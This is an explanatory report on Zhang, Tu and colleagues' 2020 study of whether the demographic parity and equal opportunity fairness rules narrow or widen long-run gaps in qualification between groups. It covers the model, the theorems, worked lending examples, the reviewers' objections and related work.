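# Do fair decisions improve long-term qualification? The 2020 study by Xueru Zhang, Mingyan Liu and colleagues

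## The question and the one-step result that preceded it

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies automated decisions whose benefits and burdens fall unequally on different groups. The standard example is a credit model that rejects far more applicants of one race than of another. The usual remedy is a fairness rule, which lets the lender pursue profit but requires some statistic of its decisions, such as the share of applicants it accepts, to be equal across groups. Researchers mostly test such rules on a fixed data set. But a loan, a job or a university place changes the person who gets it, and a refusal may change the person who does not, so each round of decisions affects the next round of applicants. A rule that equalises decisions today may therefore narrow or widen the differences between two groups in the long run.

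Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study that long run mathematically. They follow the share of truly qualified people in each of two groups (for loans, the people who would repay) as an institution repeatedly makes decisions under a fairness rule. They find that the same rule can narrow or widen the gap between the groups, depending on how people respond to being accepted or rejected and on how the observed score relates to qualification in each group.

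The study has seven authors: Xueru Zhang and Mingyan Liu of the University of Michigan; Ruibo Tu and Hedvig Kjellström of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden; Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz; Kun Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University; and Cheng Zhang of Microsoft Research. Xueru Zhang and Tu contributed equally as lead authors. Xueru Zhang and Mingyan Liu had already worked together on the delayed effects of fairness rules.

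That earlier work, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019), concerns groups that leave a system that serves them badly. For example, if a speech recognition product misunderstands non-native speakers, some of them stop using it, the next training data contain fewer of them, and the product gets worse for those who stay. In the model, a group's size next round is its present size times a retention rate, plus a fixed number of newcomers, and retention falls as the group's error rate rises. A developer who minimises average error over all users then favours the larger group, and a group that has begun to lose share keeps losing it. Equal error rates stop this decline because errors drive people out, but three other common rules (one threshold for everybody, equal acceptance rates, equal false positive rates) do not. Mingyan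 Liu and her co-authors concluded that a fairness rule has to fit what people react to, and the 2020 study applies the same concern to who is qualified rather than who stays. In 2021 she and Xueru Zhang published a survey of fairness in sequential decisions, which Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) list among the predecessors of their own survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*.

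### Two fairness rules

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 30 applicants would repay, compared with 60 in group B. The bank cannot tell which applicants would repay, so it uses a credit score, which is a good but imperfect guide. It lends to 50 people in group B, 48 of whom would repay.

Demographic parity requires the bank to accept both groups at the same rate. The bank must then also lend to 50 people in A. Only 30 people in that group would repay, so at least 20 of those loans will fail.

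Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept *qualified* applicants at the same rate in both groups. The bank accepted 48 of the 60 qualified applicants in B, or 80%, so it must accept 24 of the 30 in A. It will also accept a few applicants in A who will default, say four, which makes 28 loans. The bank then satisfies the rule while accepting 50% of B and 28% of A.

The example holds group B's loans fixed to keep the arithmetic short. Under either rule, a real bank would adjust both groups at once, lending less in one and more in the other to find the most profitable combination the rule allows. Much of what follows depends on the bank being able to adjust both groups.

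### What one round of lending does to a group

Lydia T. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether these rules help the disadvantaged group once the loans have run their course. (Moritz Hardt, who had helped introduce equal opportunity two years before, is one of the authors.) Their model covers a single round. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), and higher scores mean better odds. Repayment raises the score by an amount c₊, and default changes it by a negative amount c₋, so the expected score change from getting a loan is

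Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

People whom the bank turns down keep their scores, on average. The change in the group's mean score then adds up the expected changes of those who got loans:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends at that score. If Δμ is below zero, the policy does "active harm" to the group. If Δμ is merely lower than it would have been under the unconstrained policy, the one that maximises the bank's immediate profit with no fairness rule, the policy does "relative harm". A group can thus gain from a policy and still suffer relative harm.

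The paper's main tool is the outcome curve, which plots Δμ against the fraction of the group that receives loans. The bank lends to the highest scorers first. They are almost certain to repay, so each loan raises the group's mean score. Loans to people with lower scores raise it less. The curve peaks where Δ(x) reaches zero, then falls as the bank lends to people who are more likely to be hurt than helped. If lending goes far enough, the curve drops below zero, and lending causes active harm by lowering the group's mean score overall.

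To work out where a profit-seeking bank stops on this curve, Lydia T. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. They reason that a bank loses the sum lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays, so it needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does. The numbers below use values from their experiment: a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score, and default subtracts 150.

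| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit (repaid loan = 1) | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −1 | −15 |

The unconstrained bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and a loan raises a borrower's expected score whenever that chance is above about 67%. Every loan the bank makes therefore raises the borrower's expected score, so the sum Δμ contains no negative terms and the group's mean cannot fall. This argument depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default took away 450 points instead of 150, a borrower would need an 86% chance of repaying to gain on average, and the bank would profit from some loans that lowered the borrower's expected score.

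A fairness rule can help the group in the interval between 67% and 80%. There, the unconstrained bank lends less than would be best for the group, and a rule that raises lending somewhat moves the group towards the peak of its curve. Both rules can do this if the two groups are of suitable sizes.

Both rules can also lead the bank to lend too much to A. Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the single acceptance rate that earns the most profit across the two groups combined. If A is a small minority, losses on its loans barely affect the total, so the common rate is close to the one the bank would choose for B alone. Lydia T. Liu and colleagues prove that if lending to A at B's rate would lower A's mean score, demographic parity does active harm to A whenever A's share of the population is small enough. A parallel result holds for equal opportunity, where the bank matches acceptance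 rates among qualified applicants only. The danger is therefore greatest for small groups with lower scores, which these rules are usually meant to help.

Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. This happens when the chance of repayment varies widely within that group, A. Suppose that 20 of A's 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 80 have a 5% chance, while in B 50 members are at 90% and 50 at 50%. With no rule, a bank that breaks even at 80% lends to 20 people in A and 50 in B. Those loans reach 19 of the 23 expected repayers in A (83%) but only 45 of the 70 in B (64%), so by the standard of equal opportunity the bank treats B badly. The bank loses least by cutting A's loans from 20 to about 16, since raising B's figure would mean lending at a loss.

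Lydia T. Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. In some settings demographic parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and in others the reverse holds. When the groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift, equal opportunity tends to be safer because it increases lending more cautiously. Measurement error strengthens the case for either rule, because a bank that underestimates A's scores lends to A too little, so lending can increase further before it causes harm. The paper also suggests dropping the rules and maximising Δμ for the disadvantaged group directly, subject to a cap on the bank's lost profit. This requires a reliable estimate of Δ(x), which lenders may well not have.

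### The credit-score experiment

Lydia T. Liu and colleagues applied the theory to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, published by the US Federal Reserve and usually called the FICO data. The scores run from 300 to 850. The experiment compares two groups, Black (18% of the population) and non-Hispanic white (82%), with the shares based on national figures.

For each group, these data give the distribution of scores and the fraction of people at each score who defaulted, meaning that they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. This measure describes a person's accounts in general, not a particular loan that a bank chose to make. The data also do not show how a loan affects the borrower's later score, so the 75-point gain and the 150-point loss are modelling choices.

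When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, an outcome called active harm. Equal opportunity left that group with roughly the same expected gain as the unconstrained policy. At a cost ratio of ten instead of four, the bank breaks even only at a repayment chance of about 91% and lends so sparingly that neither rule caused active harm. A fairness rule has more room to help in such a setting, where the bank's profit and borrowers' interests differ widely. The experiment shows that active harm can arise with realistic score distributions. How often it arises in actual lending depends on the two invented score changes and the bank's cost ratio.

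### When the fairer policy suits the lender too

Eight years later, in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the same model to ask a more hopeful question. A lender chooses among policies that give more or less weight to fairness, and on the original data, more fairness always leaves the lender worse off. They asked whether a fairer policy can still be at least as good for both lender and borrowers, and better for one of them, when the applicants come back. In their version, rejection can also lower a score, and they judge each policy on the population it produces.

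A loan to an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing on average today. If the applicant repays, the score rises and the next loan is profitable, but if the applicant defaults, the score falls and the lender refuses the next request, losing nothing further. Lending slightly below the break-even point therefore pays off later, and Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under this condition ignoring fairness, or giving it only a little weight, is never the best choice.

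The theorem applies most directly to a "Rawlsian" notion of fairness, which improves the position of the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. Simulations on the FICO data used a 150-point penalty for default and 50 points for rejection. The policy at which fairness became beneficial left the threshold for white applicants unchanged and lowered the score threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620, 580 and 550 when the reward for repayment was 37.5, 75 and 150 points respectively.

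A lender can satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity partly by turning away more of the advantaged group. The lender then benefits only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other. In the simulation that sought equal rejection rates, the gain was too small, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness. The simulations also measure borrowers' outcomes by rejection rates, not by later qualification. When Valdrighi and colleagues judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions and allowed scores only to fall, the lender's results improved because Black applicants became less qualified and were easier to reject correctly.

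### What one step leaves open

These results all concern a single round of consequences. Lydia T. Liu and colleagues defend this restriction because designers usually re-evaluate a system after a known interval, and because the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the decisions over longer periods. But when scores change, the bank's thresholds change too, and an early loss may grow or reverse. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, simulated a reversal on the same credit data. Demographic parity first set the better-off group back, then raised both groups above that group's starting level.

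Some earlier multi-round models rest on two strong assumptions. In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) assume that the institution sees directly who is qualified and that both groups respond to decisions in the same way. Williams and Kolter also give both groups the same dynamics, and their proof that fairness rules bring the groups together assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Zhang, Tu and colleagues drop both assumptions, so the institution sees only a score and each group may respond in its own way.

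## How the model works

Zhang and colleagues model a round of decisions that repeats indefinitely. At the start of a round, each member of group a or group b is either qualified (y = 1) or unqualified (y = 0). The institution cannot see which, but it sees the person's group and a score x, and it either accepts (d = 1) or rejects (d = 0) the person. The person then responds to the decision, perhaps by working harder or easing off. That response determines whether the person is qualified in the next round, when the institution sees a new score and decides again.

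Qualified people tend to score higher, so a person's score is evidence of whether they are qualified. Each group has two feature distributions, G₁ for the scores of its qualified members and G₀ for those of its unqualified members. These distributions can differ between groups, because equally qualified people from different backgrounds can score differently. They stay fixed over time, so a group's overall score distribution changes only when its qualification rate α changes. That overall distribution is a mixture of G₁ with weight α and G₀ with weight 1 − α.

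This set-up is called a partially observed Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present decision. "Partially observed" means that the decision-maker can't see the state, which is the person's qualification, and sees only a clue to it, the score. Engineers who use such processes, for example to steer robots, usually look for a plan that gives good results over many steps. The institution here instead follows a myopic policy, choosing whatever benefits it most in the current round.

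### Why the institution uses a score threshold

The institution gains u₊ when it accepts a qualified person and loses u₋ when it accepts an unqualified one. Rejecting someone brings neither gain nor loss. The institution therefore needs to know how likely a person with score x is to be qualified. Zhang and colleagues call this chance the qualification profile, γ(x), and Bayes' rule gives

γ(x) = 1 / [ (G₀(x)/G₁(x)) · (1/α − 1) + 1 ].

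The probability γ that a person with a given score is qualified rises with the score, because high scores are relatively more common among qualified people. It also rises with the group's qualification rate, so the same score indicates a higher chance of being qualified in a group where more people are qualified.

Accepting someone with score x brings an expected gain of γ(x)u₊ − (1 − γ(x))u₋. This is positive when γ(x) exceeds u₋/(u₊ + u₋). Since γ rises with the score, the best unconstrained policy is to accept everybody at or above a threshold θ, where

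γ(θ) = u₋/(u₊ + u₋).

If accepting an unqualified applicant loses four times as much as accepting a qualified one earns, the right-hand side is 80%, the same break-even point as in the lending example above. Applicants in both groups need the same chance of being qualified to be accepted, but the score that corresponds to this chance is lower in the group with a larger share of qualified people, as long as the feature distributions are the same.

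Under a fairness rule, the institution's best policy is still to set a score threshold for each group. If a policy accepts 40% of each group, replacing it with one that accepts the top-scoring 40% of each keeps the acceptance rates equal and earns the institution at least as much. A similar replacement works for equal opportunity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already published much the same result in 2017.

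The location of the fair thresholds is the subject of Lemma 1. For demographic parity, with pₐ and p_b as the two groups' shares of the population, they satisfy

pₐ γₐ(θₐ) + p_b γ_b(θ_b) = u₋/(u₊ + u₋).

Suppose the institution raises the common acceptance rate slightly, taking in a few borderline applicants from each group in proportion to the groups' sizes. It should stop raising the rate when these applicants break even on average across the two groups. At that point, it accepts some people from one group at an expected loss and turns away some from the other who would have been profitable. Each group's threshold now depends on both groups' qualification rates, so a change in one group alters how the institution treats the other.

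### How people respond to a decision

Four transition probabilities describe how a group responds to the institution's decisions. T₀₀ is the chance that an unqualified person whom the institution rejects will be qualified next round, and T₀₁ is the same chance after acceptance. T₁₀ and T₁₁ are the corresponding chances for someone who is already qualified. Each probability combines all the factors that might matter, including the person's willingness to make an effort, the burden of that effort and the support available in the community.

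Acceptance can raise or lower these chances. A loan may pay for the equipment that makes a business viable (a leg-up effect), while a student who already has a place may stop studying (a lack-of-motivation effect). Condition 1 in the paper groups the possible cases by which effect is stronger among the unqualified and which is stronger among the qualified.

| Case | Acceptance, compared with rejection, for the unqualified | Acceptance, compared with rejection, for the qualified |
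|---|---|---|
| (A) Lack of motivation dominates | lowers the chance (T₀₁ ≤ T₀₀) | lowers the chance (T₁₁ ≤ T₁₀) |
| (B) Leg-up dominates | raises the chance (T₀₁ ≥ T₀₀) | raises the chance (T₁₁ ≥ T₁₀) |
| (C) Mixed | raises the chance | lowers the chance |
| (D) Mixed | lowers the chance | raises the chance |

Most of the theory concerns (A) and (B). In the mixed cases, lowering the threshold helps some members of a group and hurts others, and a small change in the numbers can reverse the conclusion.

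A group's qualification rate in the next round combines the people who stay qualified with those who become qualified:

α(t+1) = g₀ · (1 − α(t)) + g₁ · α(t).

Here g₀ is the average chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified, and g₁ is the average chance that a qualified member remains so. Each is a weighted average of two transition probabilities:

g₀ = T₀₀ · (share of the unqualified rejected) + T₀₁ · (share of the unqualified accepted)

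g₁ = T₁₀ · (share of the qualified rejected) + T₁₁ · (share of the qualified accepted)

The threshold sets those shares. A fairness rule therefore affects future qualification in only one way, by moving people between acceptance and rejection.

### Two rounds worked by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the dynamics with two groups of equal size. In both, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, centred on 5 for the qualified and −5 for the unqualified. The institution gains as much from a qualified person as it loses from an unqualified one, so it breaks even on someone with a 50% chance of being qualified. The groups differ only in their responses, with (T₀₀, T₀₁, T₁₀, T₁₁) equal to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) for group a and (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) for group b. Both are leg-up cases. The paper plots the paths but doesn't list the values, so the figures below were calculated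 for this report from the paper's formulas.

Suppose half of each group is qualified at the start. The best threshold is then 0 in both groups, and the institution accepts 84.1% of the qualified and 15.9% of the unqualified. Both fairness rules already hold, so imposing them changes nothing in this round. The outcome per 100 members is as follows (rounded, so the columns may not add up).

| Present state and decision | Members | Qualified next round, group a | Qualified next round, group b |
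|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 42.1 | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| Qualified, rejected | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 42.1 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| Total | 100 | 62.6 | 41.6 |

After one round of identical treatment, the two groups differ by 21 points. Most of this gap arises because unqualified people who were rejected become qualified four times as often in group a.

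The policies diverge in the second round. With no fairness rule, the institution lowers its threshold for group a, where more people are now qualified, and raises it for group b. Under equal opportunity, it must use the same threshold for both groups because qualified people have the same score distribution in each. It then chooses the best threshold for the combined pool, in which 52.1% of people are qualified. Demographic parity requires a *higher* threshold for group a than for group b. An applicant at the threshold has about a 73% chance of being qualified in group a and 27% in group b, which average to the required 50%.

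| Policy in round two | Threshold (a / b) | Accepted (a / b) | Qualified afterwards (a / b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −1.29 / 0.85 | 65% / 40% | 69.6% / 36.1% |
| Equal opportunity | −0.21 / −0.21 | 60% / 45% | 68.2% / 37.7% |
| Demographic parity | 1.22 / −1.66 | 53% / 53% | 66.1% / 40.1% |

The gap grows under all three policies, to about 33, 31 and 26 points respectively. Both rules slow its growth because, in a leg-up case, each extra acceptance in group b raises that group's rate and each lost acceptance in group a lowers group a's rate. Where the process ends up determines whether such rules still help in the long run and what happens when acceptance weakens motivation.

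### Where the process settles

An equilibrium is a pair of qualification rates that reproduces itself. Setting α(t+1) equal to α(t) in the update equation and rearranging gives the balance equation, which must hold in each group:

1/α − 1 = (1 − g₁)/g₀.

A group's qualification rate settles when as many people lose their qualification each round as gain it. In the worked example with no fairness rule, group b settles at about 26%. Of every 100 members, roughly nine lose their qualification each round and nine others gain it. Group a settles at about 78%.

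Theorem 1 guarantees at least one equilibrium whenever all the transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds vary continuously with the qualification rates. The proof first holds one group's rate fixed. As the other group's rate α goes from 0 to 1, the left side of its balance equation falls from infinity to zero while the right side stays between two positive limits, so the two sides must be equal at some value of α. Repeating this for every fixed rate, and for both groups, traces one curve per group across the square of possible rates. The two curves must cross, and any crossing is an equilibrium.

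The model can have more than one equilibrium. In a leg-up case, a group with many qualified members faces a low threshold, receives many acceptances and stays qualified. The same group could instead be stuck with few qualified members, a high threshold and few acceptances. Theorem 2 gives conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium under the institution's optimal policies. These conditions concern h, the right side of the balance equation, (1 − g₁)/g₀. When lack of motivation dominates, the equilibrium is unique if a change in one group's qualification rate always changes the other group's h by a smaller amount. When the leg-up effect dominates, a change in a group's rate must also change its own h by a smaller amount. Both requirements hold if acceptance and rejection have sufficiently similar effects on people.

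This condition is hard to meet in leg-up cases, and the worked example doesn't meet it. With no fairness rule, h for group b falls from 5 when almost nobody is qualified to 0.6 when almost everybody is, so it must change faster than α somewhere in between. The example still has only one equilibrium, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Groups may never reach an equilibrium, even when only one exists. Suppose a score carries almost no information, an institution breaks even when 50% of the people it accepts are qualified, and people have a 90% chance of being qualified after a rejection but only 10% after an acceptance. If 60% of the group is qualified, the institution accepts nearly everyone, and the rate drops to about 10%. It then rejects everyone, and the rate jumps to 90%. The rate keeps swinging between 10% and 90% and never settles at the only equilibrium,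 50%. Zhang and colleagues found such oscillation in their simulations of recidivism. They note that a stronger condition, under which each round brings any two starting points closer together, would guarantee that the rates converge.

### What the reviewers questioned

Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper for the NeurIPS conference, and their main doubts were about the assumptions just described. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper and thought the novelty of the setting outweighed the concerns about its framing.

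The institution cannot see who is qualified, but it knows γ, the exact probability that each applicant is qualified. A reviewer argued that this makes the model only a small step beyond earlier ones in which the institution sees qualification directly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the idealisation and note that in practice an institution would estimate γ from data. Another reviewer pointed out that a lender learns who repays only from the people it lends to, and Zhang and colleagues replied that this was a separate problem.

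Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality in the whole population. Equal opportunity cannot be checked on accepted applicants alone, because their acceptance rate is 100% in both groups whatever the lender does. Qualification rates among accepted applicants can also mislead. If a bank lends to 50 people in one group and 10 in another, and 90% repay in each, its records show no gap in repayment rates.

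Their lending simulation indicates the size of the error. Credit scores run from 1 to 10, rising by one after repayment and falling by one after default. The researchers measured the gap between the groups' acceptance rates among people who would repay. Four learning algorithms that had outcome data only for accepted applicants ended with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. Three of them were supposed to satisfy a fairness constraint, but they did little better than the one that only maximised reward. An algorithm with access to everyone's true outcome reached 0.05. The researchers' own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and accepts some uncertain applicants to improve its predictions, reached 0.03, though it earned the lender less than the first four did. In a school admission simulation, which measured the gap in qualification itself, the differences were much smaller. The new method reached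 0.12, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the same four algorithms.

The method of Valdrighi and colleagues assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. A strict score threshold gives applicants below it no chance. If the institution in the 2020 model had to learn γ for itself, it would therefore stop collecting evidence about the people it rejects. Any error in γ would shift the thresholds, which would change the next round's qualification rates.

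A second objection was that the transition probabilities never change. An accepted person in group b has the same chance of staying qualified whether the institution accepts 10% of the group or 90%. A reviewer complained that people in the model cannot see and react to how their whole group is treated. The authors answered that their update equation is not linear in α, since the thresholds depend on α. That is true, but this dependence comes from the institution's behaviour, and people's responses stay fixed.

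The economists Coate and Loury had modelled the missing reaction in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, employers see a noisy test result and use the same kind of threshold as above to assign workers to a demanding job or an easy one. Workers decide in advance whether to acquire the skill needed for the demanding job, and they do so only if its cost is below the wage benefit of that job multiplied by the extra chance of getting it. That extra chance depends on the standard their group faces. It is small if the standard is very low, because workers will probably get the job anyway, and also if the standard is very high, because they will probably miss it even with the skill. The share who become qualified is therefore greatest at some intermediate standard.

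Two groups that start out identical can then end up unequal. If employers expect few qualified workers in one group, they set it a harsher standard, so fewer of its members invest in the skill and the expectation comes true. Coate and Loury find that requiring equal assignment rates, which amounts to demographic parity, sometimes breaks this cycle. In other cases, employers meet the requirement by lowering the group's standard so far that its members have little reason to acquire the skill, and employers' negative belief about the group persists or worsens.

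This matters for Condition 1 because, if people respond as Coate and Loury describe, easing a very harsh standard encourages investment and easing a lenient one discourages it. Whether lower thresholds help or hurt a group would then depend on the current standard, which the fairness rule changes, so it could not be a permanent feature of the group. Zhang and colleagues regard Coate and Loury's 1993 model as closer to a different line of work, in which people choose their qualifications strategically and both groups respond alike. Their own transition probabilities are meant to capture the overall effect of all such motives. That is reasonable when a policy changes a group's prospects only slightly, but much less so when the change is large.

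The remaining objection is that a bank may look at an applicant's earlier loans and refusals, whereas in the model only the present round counts. The authors replied that lenders usually condense history into a summary such as a credit score, which can serve as the state. A richer version of the model could work that way, but in the version they analyse, each new score depends only on the person's group and current qualification. Someone who has just become qualified after five rejections therefore has the same score distribution as a member of the same group who has been qualified all along.

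## When the fairness rules narrow or widen the gap

Zhang and colleagues judge a fairness rule by comparing the gap between the two groups' qualification rates at equilibrium under the rule with the gap under the unconstrained policy. Whether the rule narrows or widens the gap depends on why the groups differ, and three theorems cover three possible reasons. All three assume that each policy has a single equilibrium, so there is only one long-run outcome to compare for each policy.

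### When the groups would end up equal anyway

Theorem 3 concerns groups that would reach the same qualification rate without a fairness rule. According to the theorem, imposing either rule keeps the rates equal if the groups' feature distributions match and makes them unequal if the distributions differ.

For any feature distributions and any target qualification rate, the theorem shows that some set of transition probabilities brings both groups to that rate. The proof uses probabilities that give qualified and unqualified members the same chance of being qualified next round at the institution's chosen threshold. The theorem does not show that such equality is common, and Zhang and colleagues expect inequality to be the usual case because equality requires such specific probabilities.

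When the groups have the same score distributions and qualification rates, the institution already treats them identically, so imposing either rule changes nothing. Suppose instead that half of each group is qualified, but the score separates qualified from unqualified people more sharply in group a. An institution that breaks even on people with a 50% chance of being qualified might accept 84% of the qualified people in group a and 69% in group b. Equal opportunity makes it raise the threshold for group a and lower it for group b. Group b ends up with a higher qualification rate than group a if acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and a lower one if acceptance weakens their motivation.

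The theorem is slightly too strong. If the scores in this example follow symmetric bell curves, the institution accepts exactly half of each group, so demographic parity already holds and imposing it does not change the equality. Both rules also hold if everyone in group b scores ten points lower than an equivalent person in group a, because the institution sets b's threshold ten points lower. The proof wrongly assumes that any difference in the distributions forces the institution to move its thresholds, when a rule disturbs the equality only if the unconstrained policy violates that rule.

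### When the groups respond differently

Theorem 4 covers the case where the two groups have the same feature distributions but different transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of college admission tests. Equally prepared applicants score alike whatever their background, but after a rejection richer families can pay for more preparation. Both fairness rules narrow the gap when the leg-up effect dominates in both groups and widen it when lack of motivation dominates, but the group that was behind stays behind in either case.

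Suppose group a has the higher qualification rate. As in the two-round example above, the unconstrained threshold is lower for a, equal opportunity requires a single threshold between the two unconstrained ones, and demographic parity puts a's threshold above b's. Under either rule, the institution accepts fewer people from a and more from b than it would without the rule. This raises b's qualification rate and lowers a's if acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and does the opposite if acceptance makes them ease off.

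These changes alter the next round's thresholds, so the proof must also rule out a later reversal. The first step is to find where group b would settle if a's rate were held fixed. Under a fairness rule, a higher rate in a makes the institution more lenient towards both groups. If a's rate equalled b's unconstrained rate, the rule would have no effect and b would settle where it does without one. Since a's rate is higher than that, the institution is more lenient and, in a leg-up case, b settles higher. By the same argument, a settles below its own unconstrained rate. The conditions for a single equilibrium ensure that b's rate responds by less than any change in a's, so b never catches up. When lack of motivation dominates, leniency lowers b's rate, and the two groups move apart.

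The two-round example in the previous section was a leg-up case. The table shows the rates its groups settle at, found by solving the model's equations. It also includes an invented lack-of-motivation case with the same scores and costs, where (T₀₀, T₀₁, T₁₀, T₁₁) is (0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7) for group a and (0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5) for group b.

| Case | No rule (a / b) | Equal opportunity (a / b) | Demographic parity (a / b) |
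|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 78.4% / 25.5% | 72.7% / 34.1% | 68.0% / 41.0% |
| Gap in points | 53 | 39 | 27 |
| Lack of motivation | 68.6% / 43.9% | 70.1% / 42.0% | 73.0% / 37.9% |
| Gap in points | 25 | 28 | 35 |

In the leg-up case, demographic parity halves the gap, but about two-fifths of that reduction comes from group a becoming less qualified. The proof shows that whenever a fairness rule narrows the gap in this setting, the stronger group ends up with a lower qualification rate than it would have without the rule. Someone who cares about how many people are qualified, as well as equality, would see that as a drawback.

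Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated groups with the same bell-curve score distributions, drawing nine random sets of transition probabilities for each type of response. In one lack-of-motivation draw, the gap was 18.5 percentage points with no rule, 21.1 under equal opportunity and 28.0 under demographic parity. In one leg-up draw, the corresponding gaps were 61.3, 48.7 and 36.1. In all eighteen draws, the gap changed in the direction the theorem predicts, and demographic parity always had the larger effect. Some effects were tiny. In another leg-up draw, neither rule reduced a gap of 2.7 points by more than 0.1. Since the simulations use the model's own equations, they check the mathematics and show the typical size of the effects, but they don't test how real applicants respond.

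### When the scores of the unqualified differ

Theorem 5 covers the reverse case, in which both groups respond to decisions in the same way but their scores differ. Zhang and colleagues again use college admission as the example, this time with a test biased against one group. Under Condition 2, which specifies the bias, qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups, while unqualified people in group b tend to score lower than unqualified people in group a. More precisely, the ratio of a's unqualified density to b's rises steadily with the score, so the two density curves cross at a single score, x̂.

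Below x̂, unqualified people are more common in b's curve than in a's. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against an applicant from b, and the institution sets a higher threshold for b if its thresholds lie in this range. Qualified people in b then need a higher score to be accepted than qualified people in a. In a leg-up case, the missing acceptances keep b's qualification rate below a's.

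The theorem needs the thresholds to lie below x̂, and it secures this with a condition on the institution's gains and losses:

u₊/u₋ ≥ [G₀(x̂)/G₁(x̂)] · (1 − T₁₀)/T₀₀.

The last fraction is the ratio of unqualified to qualified people that a group would reach if the institution rejected everybody. The condition means that the institution would accept a person scoring x̂ even from a group with that ratio.

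This requirement is demanding. If scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, centred on 5 for the qualified, −5 for a's unqualified and −10 for b's, the crossing point is −7.5. There, the unqualified density in either group is about 20 times the qualified density. With T₀₀ at 0.4 and T₁₀ at 0.5, the institution would have to gain 25 times as much from a qualified person as it loses from an unqualified one. Its unconstrained threshold for a would then lie below the average score of a's unqualified members, so it would accept more than half of them. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan falls far short of this requirement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rules may also narrow the gap for a cautious lender, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

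When the condition holds in a leg-up case, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Qualified people score alike in both groups, so the rule again sets a single threshold for both. This threshold is lower than b's unconstrained one and higher than a's, so b gains acceptances and a loses them. But b's unqualified members still score lower than a's, so fewer of them pass the threshold and receive the leg-up, and b does not overtake a.

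Demographic parity either narrows the gap or puts group a behind. Under Condition 2, the update equation makes the outcome depend on the transition probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the feature distributions. Suppose each group has 100 members, 50 of them qualified, and the institution accepts 50 people from each. It can identify b's unqualified members more easily, so it might accept 45 qualified and 5 unqualified people from b, compared with 40 and 10 from a. If acceptance raises everyone's chance of being qualified next round by the same amount, both groups gain the same number of qualified people and stay level. If it raises that chance by 30 percentage points for the qualified and 20 for the unqualified, b gains 14.5 qualified people and a gains 14, so b moves ahead. If the two effects are swapped, b gains 10.5 and a gains 11, so a moves ahead.

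The differences in this example are small, and so were the gaps in the study's nine random draws for this setting. In one draw, the gap was 26.4 points with no rule, 17.4 under equal opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity. In another, it was 2.1 points with no rule and 1.8 under equal opportunity, and demographic parity reversed it, leaving group a behind by 0.06 points. Demographic parity reversed the order in five of the nine draws, but never by more than 0.06 points. An anonymous reviewer had asked Zhang and colleagues what they knew about the gap after such a reversal, and Theorem 5 does not limit its size.

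Theorems 4 and 5 each consider only one source of inequality, so neither applies to groups that differ in both their scores and their responses. Theorem 5 also does not cover lack of motivation.

### Why the one-step model warns of a different harm

Lydia T. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules can hurt the group they are meant to help, but the harm in their model has another cause.

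| | Lydia T. Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One round | Equilibrium after many rounds |
| Outcome | Change in a group's mean score | Share of a group that is qualified |
| Effect of rejection | None on average | Set by T₀₀ and T₁₀ |
| Harm to the weaker group | Extra loans end in default | Extra acceptances weaken motivation |

In the one-step model, lending more helps a group up to a point and then hurts it. Theorem 4 has no such turning point, so in a leg-up case every extra acceptance helps, even a loan to someone who will default. This assumes that a borrower who defaults is still more likely to be creditworthy next time than if the bank had refused the loan.

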